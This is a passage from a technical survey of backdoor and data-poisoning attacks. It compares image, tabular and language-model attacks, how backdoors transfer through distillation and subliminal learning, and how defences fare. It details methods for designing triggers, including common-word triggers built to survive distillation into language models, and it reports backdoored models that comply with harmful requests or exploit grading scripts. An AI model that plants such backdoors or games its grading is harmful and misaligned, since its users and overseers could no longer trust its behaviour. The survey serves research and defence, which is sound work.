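A third experiment used poisoned examples of harmful behaviour, in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is graded, under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Each training set had 970 examples. When all the examples were poisoned, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the grading instruction, compared with 4.3% for the model before this training. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading instruction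 but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. The increase is modest, and the figures come from the point in training where each run's rate was highest.

The clean data has to resemble the poison. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers with general instructions and 6.0% when they replaced them with mathematics problems, no higher than with poison alone.

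The same thing happened in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels raised this to 60.5%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4, with or without these clean images, so the clean data mainly extended the backdoor to other digits. The original *BadNets* attack also included clean images for contrast, because the attacker left the correctly labelled originals in the training set.

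Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Suppose the model can attribute a trait either to the task, such as naming birds, with weight $u$, or to the trigger, with weight $v$. In the $n_p$ poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together. The $n_c$ clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely they resemble the poisoned ones. Training in effect minimises

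$$n_p(1 - u - v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

where the constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing each weight. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-u-v) = (a + q\,n_c)\,u = c\,v$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a more prominent feature than a single name. Without clean data, the model then learns to associate the trait almost entirely with the task and shows little of it in ordinary conversation. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $v = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples rules out the task as the cause and raises $v$ to 0.76.

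More clean data cannot raise $v$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with the teacher's text, that minimum was about 500 for Qwen3-8B. However, training on 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data implanted the same backdoor in Gemma-3-4b, although the formula predicts that poisoned examples alone should never work.

Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, the backdoor still appeared but usually disappeared later in training. It never appeared in Gemma when they trained the LoRA parameters with plain stochastic gradient descent. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

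## Reading and comparing reported success rates

Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for many of the attacks described so far. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because researchers test on different inputs and divide the number of altered examples by different totals.

Two success rates reported for CIFAR-10 cover different sets of test images. Jha and colleagues reported 99.4% for FLIP after 1,000 label flips, and Xu and colleagues reported 100% for GCB at a poisoning rate of 1%. The FLIP figure covers only the 1,000 truck images in the test set, while the GCB figure covers all 9,000 images outside the target class. When Jha and colleagues redesigned FLIP to work on every class except the target, its success rate dropped from 99.4% to 88.9% with 1,000 flips, and from 87.2% to 58.1% with 500.

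Success rates close to 100% can also hide differences in attack strength. FLIP's wave and corner-patch triggers have similar success rates with 1,000 flipped labels, but with 300 the patches succeed far more often, so the comparison at 300 is more informative.

### Poisoning rates and their denominators

*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they use different poisoning rates, with no common standard. The same percentage can also refer to very different numbers of examples, depending on whether it is a share of one class or of the whole training set. If an attacker alters a share $r$ of a class that makes up a share $c$ of the training set, the altered share of the whole set is $rc$.

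| Stated rate | Total it refers to | Examples altered | Share of the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | One CIFAR-10 class (5,000 images) | 300 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | CIFAR-10 images outside the target class (45,000) | 225 | 0.45% |
| 2% | All CIFAR-10 training images (50,000) | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1% | Target class in a forest dataset (6,075 rows) | about 60 | 0.016% |

The second row follows Xu and colleagues' way of counting for GCB, and the third is FLIP with 1,000 flips. The last row comes from *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), which attacked neural networks that classify tabular data. Its forest dataset has seven classes of very unequal size, so a rate of 1% within the target class is about sixty times smaller when measured over all the data.

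Class size limits how much data a clean-label attack can poison, which also makes attacks harder to compare. Abad and colleagues tested five attacks at poisoning rates of up to 20%, but on ImageNet they could not match the other attacks' rates with Narcissus, even by poisoning every image in the class. Clean-label and dirty-label attacks cannot be compared at a 5% poisoning rate on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, where a whole class is only 1% of the data.

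The number of altered examples is useful alongside the percentage. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number predicted attack success much better than the percentage did.

### What an unpoisoned model does with the trigger

Even an unpoisoned model classifies some triggered inputs as the target class. In Dey and Islam's tests, this baseline rate was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats.

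With 1,500 flips, the success rate was 99.7% for truck to deer and 94.7% for dog to cat. Subtracting the baselines leaves increases of 99.6 and 88.6 percentage points, so the gap between the two attacks is 11 points instead of 5.

The baseline can be much higher when there are only two classes, because every mistake on a source-class input counts as a success. Pleiter and colleagues point out that a clean model with 70% accuracy would appear to have a 30% attack success rate. In one of their experiments, on the HIGGS particle-physics dataset, the trigger set three features to their most common values. Models trained on clean data already assigned nearly 90% of the triggered rows to the target class, so a reported success rate of 99% would mean that poisoning had added only about nine percentage points.

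Triggers that an attacker optimises against a surrogate carry the same risk, as the version of COMBAT without its safeguard showed.

Papers on defences also need to report the attack's success rate before the defence is applied. Abad and colleagues found that many leave it out. Reducing the success rate to 5% is a large improvement if it started at 99%, but a fairly small one if it started at 15%.

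### The main image attacks side by side

The results in the table are for CIFAR-10, except for the attack with combinations of objects, which Chen and colleagues tested on VOC 2007 photographs. The figures for the *BadNets* patch, the blended picture, the wave with correct labels and GCB come from Xu and colleagues, who ran all four attacks on the same network design, PreActResNet18. The accuracy losses for these four attacks are relative to the 93.9% accuracy of a clean PreActResNet18 model.

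| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs | Share of training set | Success rate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | Images and labels | Nothing about the victim | 1% | 73.8% | 0.7 points |
| Blended picture | Images and labels | Nothing about the victim | 1% | 94.1% | 0.2 points |
| FLIP, trucks only | Labels | All training images; victim's design and training settings | 2% | 99.4% | 1.7 points |
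| FLIP, all other classes | Labels | The same | 2% | 88.9% | 1.6 points |
| Corner score | Labels | All training images | 5% | 48.2% with the feature added, 89.9% where it occurs by chance | About 4 points (estimate) |
| Combination of objects | Labels | All annotations | 5% | 88.1% | 1.5 points of mean average precision |
| GCB | Labels | Training images; true label of every test image | 0.9% | 100% | 1.3 points |
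| Wave, correct labels | Images | Target-class images | 1% | 80.4% | 0.2 points |
| Patch and adversarial perturbation | Images | Similar images of every class | 0.15% | Above 50% for half of the target classes | None visible |
| Narcissus | Images | Target-class images; public images on the same subject | 0.05% | 47.9%, or 97.4% with the trigger at triple strength | Probably negligible |
| Checkerboard | Images | Knowledge that the task uses natural photographs | 0.04% | 95.7% | Probably negligible |

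The two "probably negligible" entries are inferences. One attack altered 25 of 50,000 images and the other altered 20, and both left all the labels correct, which should hardly affect ordinary accuracy.

The label-only attacks reduce accuracy by at least 1.3 points, while none of the attacks that alter images has a measured loss above 0.7 points, even when the labels are false. An owner who knows what accuracy to expect and monitors it closely therefore has a somewhat better chance of noticing a label-only attack. Defence papers often omit clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that only 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported it, while about 65% and 80% reported attack success.

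The *BadNets* patch does surprisingly badly, but Xu and colleagues used more varied images and a tenth of the poisoning rate of the original experiments on handwritten digits. At the same stated poisoning rate, the wave with correct labels did better than the patch with false ones (80.4% against 73.8%), so the choice of trigger can outweigh the advantage of controlling the labels.

### Repeating the FLIP experiments

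Dey and Islam repeated FLIP's truck-to-deer attack with 1,500 flips on the network that Jha and colleagues had used, ResNet-32.

| Setting | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, repeat | Success, original | Success, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.38% | 92.57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wave | 89.87% | 89.47% | 99.8% | 99.73% |
| Patch | 89.91% | 89.94% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The wave result holds up very well. But for truck to deer, Dey and Islam used the labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms only that those labels implant a backdoor in newly trained networks. Three more pairs of classes give better evidence that other researchers can use the method, because Dey and Islam generated their own labels for them with the same software. The success rates were 99.4% for car to truck, 94.7% for dog to cat and 94.4% for cat to dog.

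Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four corners, while Dey and Islam used a single corner, so the patch result is not clear evidence of a failed replication. Turner and colleagues had already found that a single corner patch works badly when training mirrors and crops the images. Here each crop kept 28 by 28 pixels of a 32-by-32 image. If every crop position is equally likely, some part of a 3-by-3 patch in one corner survives in only 9 of the 25 positions. With patches in all four corners, part of at least one always survives. A surrogate trained on the one-corner version would therefore often train on "triggered" images that contain no trigger.

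The 32.4% success rate may also have little to do with a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 2.63 points, equivalent to misclassifying about 26% of trucks, so most of the apparent success could come from the model getting worse at recognising trucks in general. Dey and Islam ran this setting only once and draw no conclusions about defences from it.

A single run can be very misleading when an attack's success rate is neither very low nor close to 100%. Jha and colleagues trained ten victims for each setting and reported the average success rate with its standard error. The standard error was 0.1 points for the wave with 1,500 flips. The average was 60.0%, with a standard error of 6.6 points, for labels designed on ResNet-32 and tested on ResNet-18 with 500 flips. Multiplying that error by the square root of ten gives a standard deviation of about 21 points between individual victims, so one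 run could easily have shown 40% or 80%. Dey and Islam report standard deviations instead, so for ten equally variable runs their "±" figures would be about three times as large as those of Jha and colleagues.

Abad and colleagues saw similar instability when they repeated a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each of a range of defences. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but attack success varied widely under more than half of the defences. They recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs and report the spread of results.

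### FLIP on six datasets

Xu and colleagues report much less favourable results for FLIP than the original paper does. They ran it on the six datasets they used for GCB and averaged the results. FLIP often had to lower clean accuracy by more than 8 points to pass an average success rate of 50%. The original paper reported success rates close to 100% with a loss of clean accuracy of less than 2 points.

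Averaging explains much of the difference. In the re-run, FLIP worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but failed on German traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet and even MNIST. An attack that always succeeds on two datasets and never on the other four has an average success rate of 33%, and the only way to raise that average is to flip more labels on datasets where flipping mostly does damage. The 8-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how much damage FLIP does on a dataset where it works.

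Xu and colleagues suggest that FLIP fails on MNIST because the plain grey digits have too few features for any combination of them to resemble a wave. The Tiny-ImageNet result is broadly consistent with the original paper, where the success rate never exceeded 57%.

The re-run also made FLIP's task harder by requiring it to make the victim classify images from every other class as class 0, aeroplanes, whereas most of the original experiments used only trucks as the source. The surrogates were PreActResNet34 networks, and the usual victim was PreActResNet18, which Xu and colleagues trained for 100 passes instead of 200. They found that FLIP failed whenever the victim's design differed much from the surrogate's. Jha and colleagues had found the attack less sensitive, with a success rate of 63.0% when they used labels produced with ResNet-32 to train VGG-19. The reason for this disagreement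 is unclear. Xu and colleagues were using FLIP as a baseline for their own attack, and researchers often have less reason to tune a baseline carefully.

The two papers' results are much closer on CIFAR-10 alone than the averages suggest. At a poisoning rate of 3%, Xu and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.3% and a clean accuracy of 91.9%, which is 2.0 points below the clean model. Jha and colleagues reported a success rate of 95.6% and a loss of 2.2 points with 1,500 flips and all other classes as sources. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Xu and colleagues put FLIP's loss in this setting at about 4 points and state that every baseline they tested lost more than 5 points on the CIFAR datasets. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the measured 2.0 points seems the best one to use for CIFAR-10.

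Their figures for GCB also vary, though by less. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its success rate on CIFAR-10 is 97.9% in the paper's introduction and 100% in the experiment that removes parts of the method.

### What it costs to keep the labels correct

Researchers have to hold the trigger, data and network fixed to measure how much leaving labels correct lowers an attack's success rate. Pleiter and colleagues did this for tabular data. Their trigger sets one numerical feature above its maximum by 10% of its range, so a feature that runs from 0 to 100 is set to 110.

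On the forest dataset, 37 dirty-label rows were enough for a successful attack on the TabNet network. The clean-label attack needed about 121 rows to reach a similar success rate. Of the two other networks, FT-Transformer was also vulnerable to the clean-label attack, but SAINT largely resisted it. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments.

On HIGGS and a loan dataset, the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate of the perturbed-label attack. Whether it also needed twice as many altered rows depends on what the rate is a share of. Both datasets have two classes. If the clean-label rate is a share of the target class, as it was for the forest data, and that class makes up about half of the rows, then the clean-label attack kept the labels correct while altering about as many rows as the perturbed-label attack.

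These experiments compare the budgets the two attacks need to reach the same success rate. They do not show how far apart the success rates would be at one fixed budget. That gap would depend on the budget chosen, since both attacks reach nearly 100% when the budget is large enough.

The choice of trigger feature mattered more than whether the labels were correct. When Pleiter and colleagues moved the dirty-label trigger from one feature to another, the poisoning rate needed for success could rise at least twentyfold. A clean-label attacker who uses a good feature could therefore need fewer poisoned rows than a dirty-label attacker who uses a bad one.

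The disadvantage of keeping labels correct varies even more for images. With the plain patch that Turner and colleagues tested, an attacker who kept the labels correct had to alter more than 16 times as many images for most target classes. But correct labels worked slightly better than false ones with the photographs that Dao and colleagues optimised for a tennis-ball trigger. Keeping labels correct seems to be a disadvantage mainly for an attacker who can't optimise the images.

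## Whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to its student

Developers often distil a large teacher model into a smaller student because the smaller model takes less compute to run. If the teacher has a backdoor, the student may acquire it, even when every image the developer supplies is clean.

### How distillation works

The user runs a set of images through the teacher, records the probabilities it outputs, and trains the student to output similar ones. Most methods first soften the teacher's probabilities with a temperature $\tau$. If $z_c$ is the teacher's logit for class $c$, the softened probability is

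$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the logits for "truck", "car" and "deer" are 6, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%, so the student also learns how similar the other classes are to a truck. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give the usual loss, which in slightly different notation is

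$$L = (1-w)\, L_{\text{label}} + w\, \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss on the user's own label for the image, if there is one. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. The weight $w$ sets how much the teacher influences training, and the factor $\tau^2$ stops the second term's gradients from shrinking at high temperatures.

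### Why most backdoors disappear

If the user distils with clean images, a backdoored teacher's outputs are nearly the same as those of a teacher without a backdoor, and they don't link the trigger to the target class. Researchers have therefore proposed distillation to remove backdoors, as in *NBA* (2024).

Jha and colleagues confirmed that distillation on clean images works as a defense against an ordinary backdoor attack. They trained a teacher on CIFAR-10 images with triggers and false labels, and it had a clean accuracy of 93.91% and an attack success rate of 99.9%. A student distilled from it on clean images had a clean accuracy of 94.39% and an attack success rate of 0.20%.

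The user's distillation images have to be clean, because a student can acquire a backdoor even from a teacher that has none. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker poisons the distillation set with images that carry a trigger and that the teacher already misclassifies as the target class. The student acquires the backdoor by learning to match the teacher's outputs on these images.

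### Simulating the student in advance

In 2021, Ge and colleagues designed the first backdoor meant to survive distillation, which they called an anti-distillation backdoor attack. The attacker trains a surrogate student alongside the teacher and optimises the trigger so that it works on both.

Wang and Zhao later found that on CIFAR-10 the trigger made students of an unpoisoned teacher output the target class for 95% to 96% of images, compared with 92% to 96% for students of the backdoored teacher. The backdoor therefore appeared to pass to students on this dataset mostly because the trigger was an adversarial perturbation that worked whether or not the teacher had a backdoor.

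On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger alone worked only about 1% of the time. The backdoored teacher's students had success rates of 54% to 62%, but their accuracy on clean images fell from about 76% to between 52% and 54%. These students also assigned many ordinary images to the target class, so adding the trigger raised the share assigned to that class by only 13 to 18 percentage points. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the attack because Wang and Zhao gave the attacker and the user separate halves of the data, whereas Ge and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the student's training set.

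Wang and Zhao instead propose an attack that needs no surrogate student. The attacker trains a clean teacher and looks for a faint pattern that nudges it towards the target class but rarely changes its prediction. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher on images with this pattern and the target label, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate and with the final layer frozen. On CIFAR-10, the pattern fooled unpoisoned models less than 5% of the time. After ordinary distillation from the backdoored teacher, the attack succeeded on students 93% to 99% of the time, and the students lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, the attack succeeded 70% to 81% of the time.

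Wang and Zhao suggest that slow fine-tuning ties the backdoor to features the teacher also uses for clean images. The teacher's outputs on those images would then contain a trace of the backdoor, and the student could learn the backdoor from that trace.

### Designing the soft labels directly

An attacker who controls the teacher's outputs can also choose them specifically to implant a backdoor in the student. Jha and colleagues do this with softFLIP, which uses the soft labels that FLIP produces before it rounds them to single classes. For each training image, the attacker mixes FLIP's soft label $\tilde{y}$ with the true label $y$:

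$$y_{\text{soft}} = \alpha\, y + (1-\alpha)\, \tilde{y}$$

The attack is strongest at $\alpha = 0$ and disappears at $\alpha = 1$, where every label is the true one. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate for students trained on CIFAR-10, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. Each figure is an average over ten students.

| $\alpha$ | ResNet-32, wave | ResNet-32, corner patches | ResNet-32, three pixels | ResNet-18, wave |
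|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.04%, 100% | 88.05%, 100% | 88.02%, 44.5% | 92.97%, 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 90.11%, 100% | 88.44%, 100% | 88.62%, 38.8% | 93.13%, 96.0% |
| 0.6 | 90.45%, 99.9% | 88.99%, 100% | 89.10%, 31.1% | 93.25%, 95.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.02%, 99.0% | 89.86%, 100% | 91.64%, 5.1% | 93.67%, 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.95%, 25.3% | 90.85%, 100% | 92.04%, 0.1% | 93.91%, 33.6% |

When $\alpha$ is above one half, the true class always has the highest probability in the soft label. At $\alpha = 0.8$, an owner who checked only each label's most probable class would find no errors, yet the wave trigger succeeds 99.0% of the time on ResNet-32. The attack depends entirely on how the remaining 20% of each label's probability is spread over the classes.

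Soft labels also reduce accuracy less than flips do. On ResNet-18, $\alpha = 0.8$ gives a success rate of 86.1% and lowers accuracy by 0.42 points, while 1,000 flips gave 81.2% and lowered it by 1.36 points. The three-pixel trigger fails here as it did with flips. At $\alpha = 0$, its success rate is 44.5%, but clean accuracy is 4.55 points below that of an unpoisoned network. If all the extra errors were on trucks, they would affect about 46% of trucks, so general damage to the network could account for the whole success rate.

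Jha and colleagues gave these labels directly to the student, without training a teacher network to output them. An attacker who publishes a model for others to download would have to do that training. The experiment is closer to an attack in which the teacher runs on the attacker's server, where the attacker can return any probabilities for an image. The attacker also has to know the user's images in advance to optimise the labels.

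### A pattern that clean images already contain

Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), the label-only attack by Lee and colleagues, avoids this requirement by using a trigger that is already common in clean images. The teacher then displays the backdoor on some of the images used for distillation, whichever ones the user picks.

The attacker first reduces every image to a small part of its content, $\phi(x)$. In the spatial version this is a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner. In the frequency version it is the low-frequency part of the image's Fourier transform, which describes broad variations in brightness and colour.

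The attacker then looks for a value of $\phi$ that many images nearly share. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate and $d$ is a distance, the attacker solves

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathrm{quantile}_\rho \big\{ d(\phi(x), p) \big\}$$

With $\rho = 5\%$, this means measuring the distance from each candidate $p$ that covers the nearest 5% of images, and choosing the candidate with the smallest distance. A sample of 10,000 images is enough for the search. In the spatial version, the chosen patch is probably smooth and nearly uniform, because blurring the images raised the share that matched it from 5% to about 12%.

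The attacker gives the target label to every training image within that distance and trains the teacher on the relabeled data. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces $\phi(x)$ in a new image with $p^*$, by pasting in the patch or substituting the low frequencies.

Lee and colleagues tested this on ImageNet against four attacks that add artificial triggers. They relabelled 5% of the images for the spatial version and 3% for the frequency version. The students trained on clean images, with $w = 0.7$ and a temperature of 4. "Half-width" means a ResNet-18 with half as many channels. The figures are attack success rates.

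| Attack | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Blended picture | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |
| Reflections | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |
| Warping | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |
| DAR, spatial | 99.95% | 96.23% | 99.93% | 94.83% |
| DAR, frequency | 100% | 96.65% | 100% | 98.96% |

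The ResNet-50 teacher lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy with the spatial version and 2.1 with the frequency version. These losses are close to those expected if it misclassified every image that naturally has the pattern. Its students lost only 2.0 and 0.4 points, so they must classify many of those images correctly. They still respond to the pattern almost every time the attacker adds it, perhaps because the attacker copies $p^*$ exactly while natural images only approximate it.

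The backdoor also passed to students with other architectures. With the ResNet-50 teacher, the spatial and frequency versions succeeded 89.9% and 84.6% of the time on EfficientNetV2, another convolutional network, and 88.4% and 96.2% of the time on DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Giving the teacher less weight weakened the spatial version more than the frequency version. In the half-width student, lowering $w$ from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the spatial version's success rate from 94.8% to 52.5% and the frequency version's from 99.0% to 94.8%.

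The attack can work even when the user's images don't come from ImageNet. Both versions succeeded 100% of the time when the user distilled on photographs from COCO, and at least 94.8% of the time on computer-generated images, although those students were only about 15% accurate. The success rate was at least 94.7% with a 50-class subset of ImageNet that included the target class, but 0% with a subset that left it out.

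Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to the absence of images that would expose the backdoor. That explanation seems incomplete for the spatial version, because its pattern is spread fairly evenly over the classes and should still occur in roughly one in twenty of the remaining images. A student trained without the target class may have no output for that class, in which case the result would have to be 0%.

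To see why DAR passes to students and other backdoors don't, Lee and colleagues looked at the network's channels, each of which responds to one kind of feature. They picked the four channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images and ranked them by how much they contributed on 20,000 clean images. For the four conventional attacks, these channels ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles, so they contributed little on clean images. DAR's channels ranked between the 28th and 79th. The gap was wider with eight channels, where DAR's ranked at the 42nd percentile or above and those of the conventional attacks at the 22nd or below. The student can copy the channels DAR relies on because they also contribute on clean images.

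DAR's attacker has full control of the teacher's training, far more control than a dishonest annotator has. The attack changes only labels, but relabelling 5% of ImageNet means giving the target label to about 60,000 images, when an ordinary class has about 1,200. A developer who bought the labels could notice this by counting the images in each class, but a user who downloads a trained teacher can't make that check because the labels don't come with it.

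### Backdoors in distilled language models

A user can distil a language model by training the student on text the teacher generates, or by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities carry much more information than the text.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored Llama 2 models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The teachers gave harmful responses to between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, while the students did so for at most 5.7%. For the "SUDO" model that Rando and Tramèr had published, the rate was 93.3% in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. The triggers were rare words or phrases that appeared in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

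An attacker who expects distillation can choose a trigger that helps the backdoor transfer. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from three words that are each common in the likely distillation data but seldom occur together. The teacher rarely misbehaves during distillation, but each word alone shifts its output probabilities slightly towards the attacker's behaviour, and the student learns these shifts. To test this explanation, they removed every Alpaca example containing any of the three words and then gradually put them back. The more of these examples the student trained on, the better the backdoor transferred.

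With Llama 3 models, the success rate for harmful requests reached 59.9% when the attacker designed triggers for three datasets and the user distilled on one of them. The rate without the trigger also matters, as results on other model families show. Each cell in the table gives the share of the student's responses that showed the attacker's behaviour, first with the trigger and then without it.

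| Teacher → student | Harmful responses | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3%, 45.3% | 49.7%, 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 25.3%, 5.1% | 62.8%, 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 20.7%, 21.1% | 68.6%, 3.3% |

The Mistral student gave as many harmful responses without the trigger as with it, so distillation made it less safe but gave it no backdoor. The instruction to answer in French did pass to all three students as a backdoor.

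*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of distilling. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of ordinary requests when a trigger was present. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused no more often than untouched models. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same 3,000 prompts refused up to 85.5% of triggered requests, again with a trigger made of common words.

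Rare triggers also passed to students through the teacher's probabilities, but less reliably. The made-up word "BadMagic" made a Gemma student the same size as its teacher refuse 41.5% of the time, and a smaller student 17.0% of the time. This seems to conflict with the idea that a student can't learn about a trigger missing from its data. One possible reason is that the same-size student started from the parameters the teacher had before the attack, so copying the teacher's outputs would tend to reproduce the teacher's other changes too. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

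Some distillation sets contain triggered prompts. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tests whether the student then copies its teacher's backdoor or learns one from the prompts. In Llama and Gemma models, students trained on the poisoned data without the teacher acquired the backdoor almost as well as distilled students. The Qwen student, which was the smallest, needed the teacher to acquire it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

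Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, the transfer of preferences through unrelated text, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
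4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often than before. No reader could remove the preference by inspecting the data, because it contains only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* shows that a shared base model is not strictly necessary but matters a great deal. The experiments compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting parameters and in the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students were trained to match probabilities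 instead of on numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

Researchers still disagree about how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two explanations. In one, most of the transfer comes from a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. In the other, the instruction adds a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquire preferences related to the teacher's, often more strongly than the teacher's own preference.

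Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in a Pythia model when all of its parameters were trained.

They also found that the student needs the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and in testing. After fine-tuning under a prompt that named the model ChatGPT, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% under its usual prompt. The system prompt works much like an unintended trigger.

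It is less clear whether subliminal learning can carry a deliberate backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues trained students on number sequences from their backdoored teachers, and the students refused 2.1% of triggered requests on average, against 2.2% for untouched models. A preference can affect everything the teacher writes, whereas a backdoor affects its output only when the trigger is present. The same method passed on knowledge of test questions. A small Qwen student's score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher trained on similar questions. Numbers from an ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4% instead. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites earlier work in which backdoors passed subliminally, so the failure with refusals may not extend to other backdoors.

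## Survival under repair, clean fine-tuning and further training

Distillation replaces a suspect model with a new one. An owner can also try to repair the model, or train on suspect data in a way that keeps a backdoor from forming. Many owners do neither and just continue training a downloaded model on their own clean data, which may weaken a backdoor they don't know about.

### What the remedies do

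Clean fine-tuning continues training on examples that the model's owner trusts. None of them contains the trigger, so the loss never penalises the model for responding to it. The backdoor fades only if the parameter changes that fit the clean examples also happen to damage it.

Pruning removes parts of the network. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. CLP, which needs no data, removes the channels whose output can change most in response to a small change in their input.

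In unlearning, the owner searches for something that acts like the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, describe one such method, I-BAU, as two nested problems, which amount to

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner problem finds the small change $\delta$ that causes the most errors on clean images, and the outer problem adjusts the parameters until that change is harmless. If the real trigger is a large change, or differs from image to image, the search may find some other change.

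Some defences change the training process. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is based on the assumption that a network learns poisoned examples fastest, so it picks out the examples whose loss falls first and trains the network to unlearn them. Others, such as ASD and PIPD, repeatedly divide the training set into trusted and suspect parts during training. With PDB, the model's owner plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's.

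### Nine defences on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues ran nine defences against nine attacks on CIFAR-10, including their own label-only attack, GCB. The table gives the attack success rate under five of the defences, and the average over all nine. MSPC looks for poisoned examples by checking whether a prediction stays the same when every pixel value is scaled up.

| Attack | CLP | ABL | ASD | MSPC | PIPD | Average of nine |
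|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 4.5% | 72.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| Blended picture | 91.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 27.2% |
| Warping | 0.8% | 26.2% | 8.8% | 54.2% | 11.4% | 35.7% |
| Wave, correct labels | 79.0% | 50.1% | 99.5% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 55.3% |
| FLIP | 20.6% | 99.0% | 62.2% | 17.2% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
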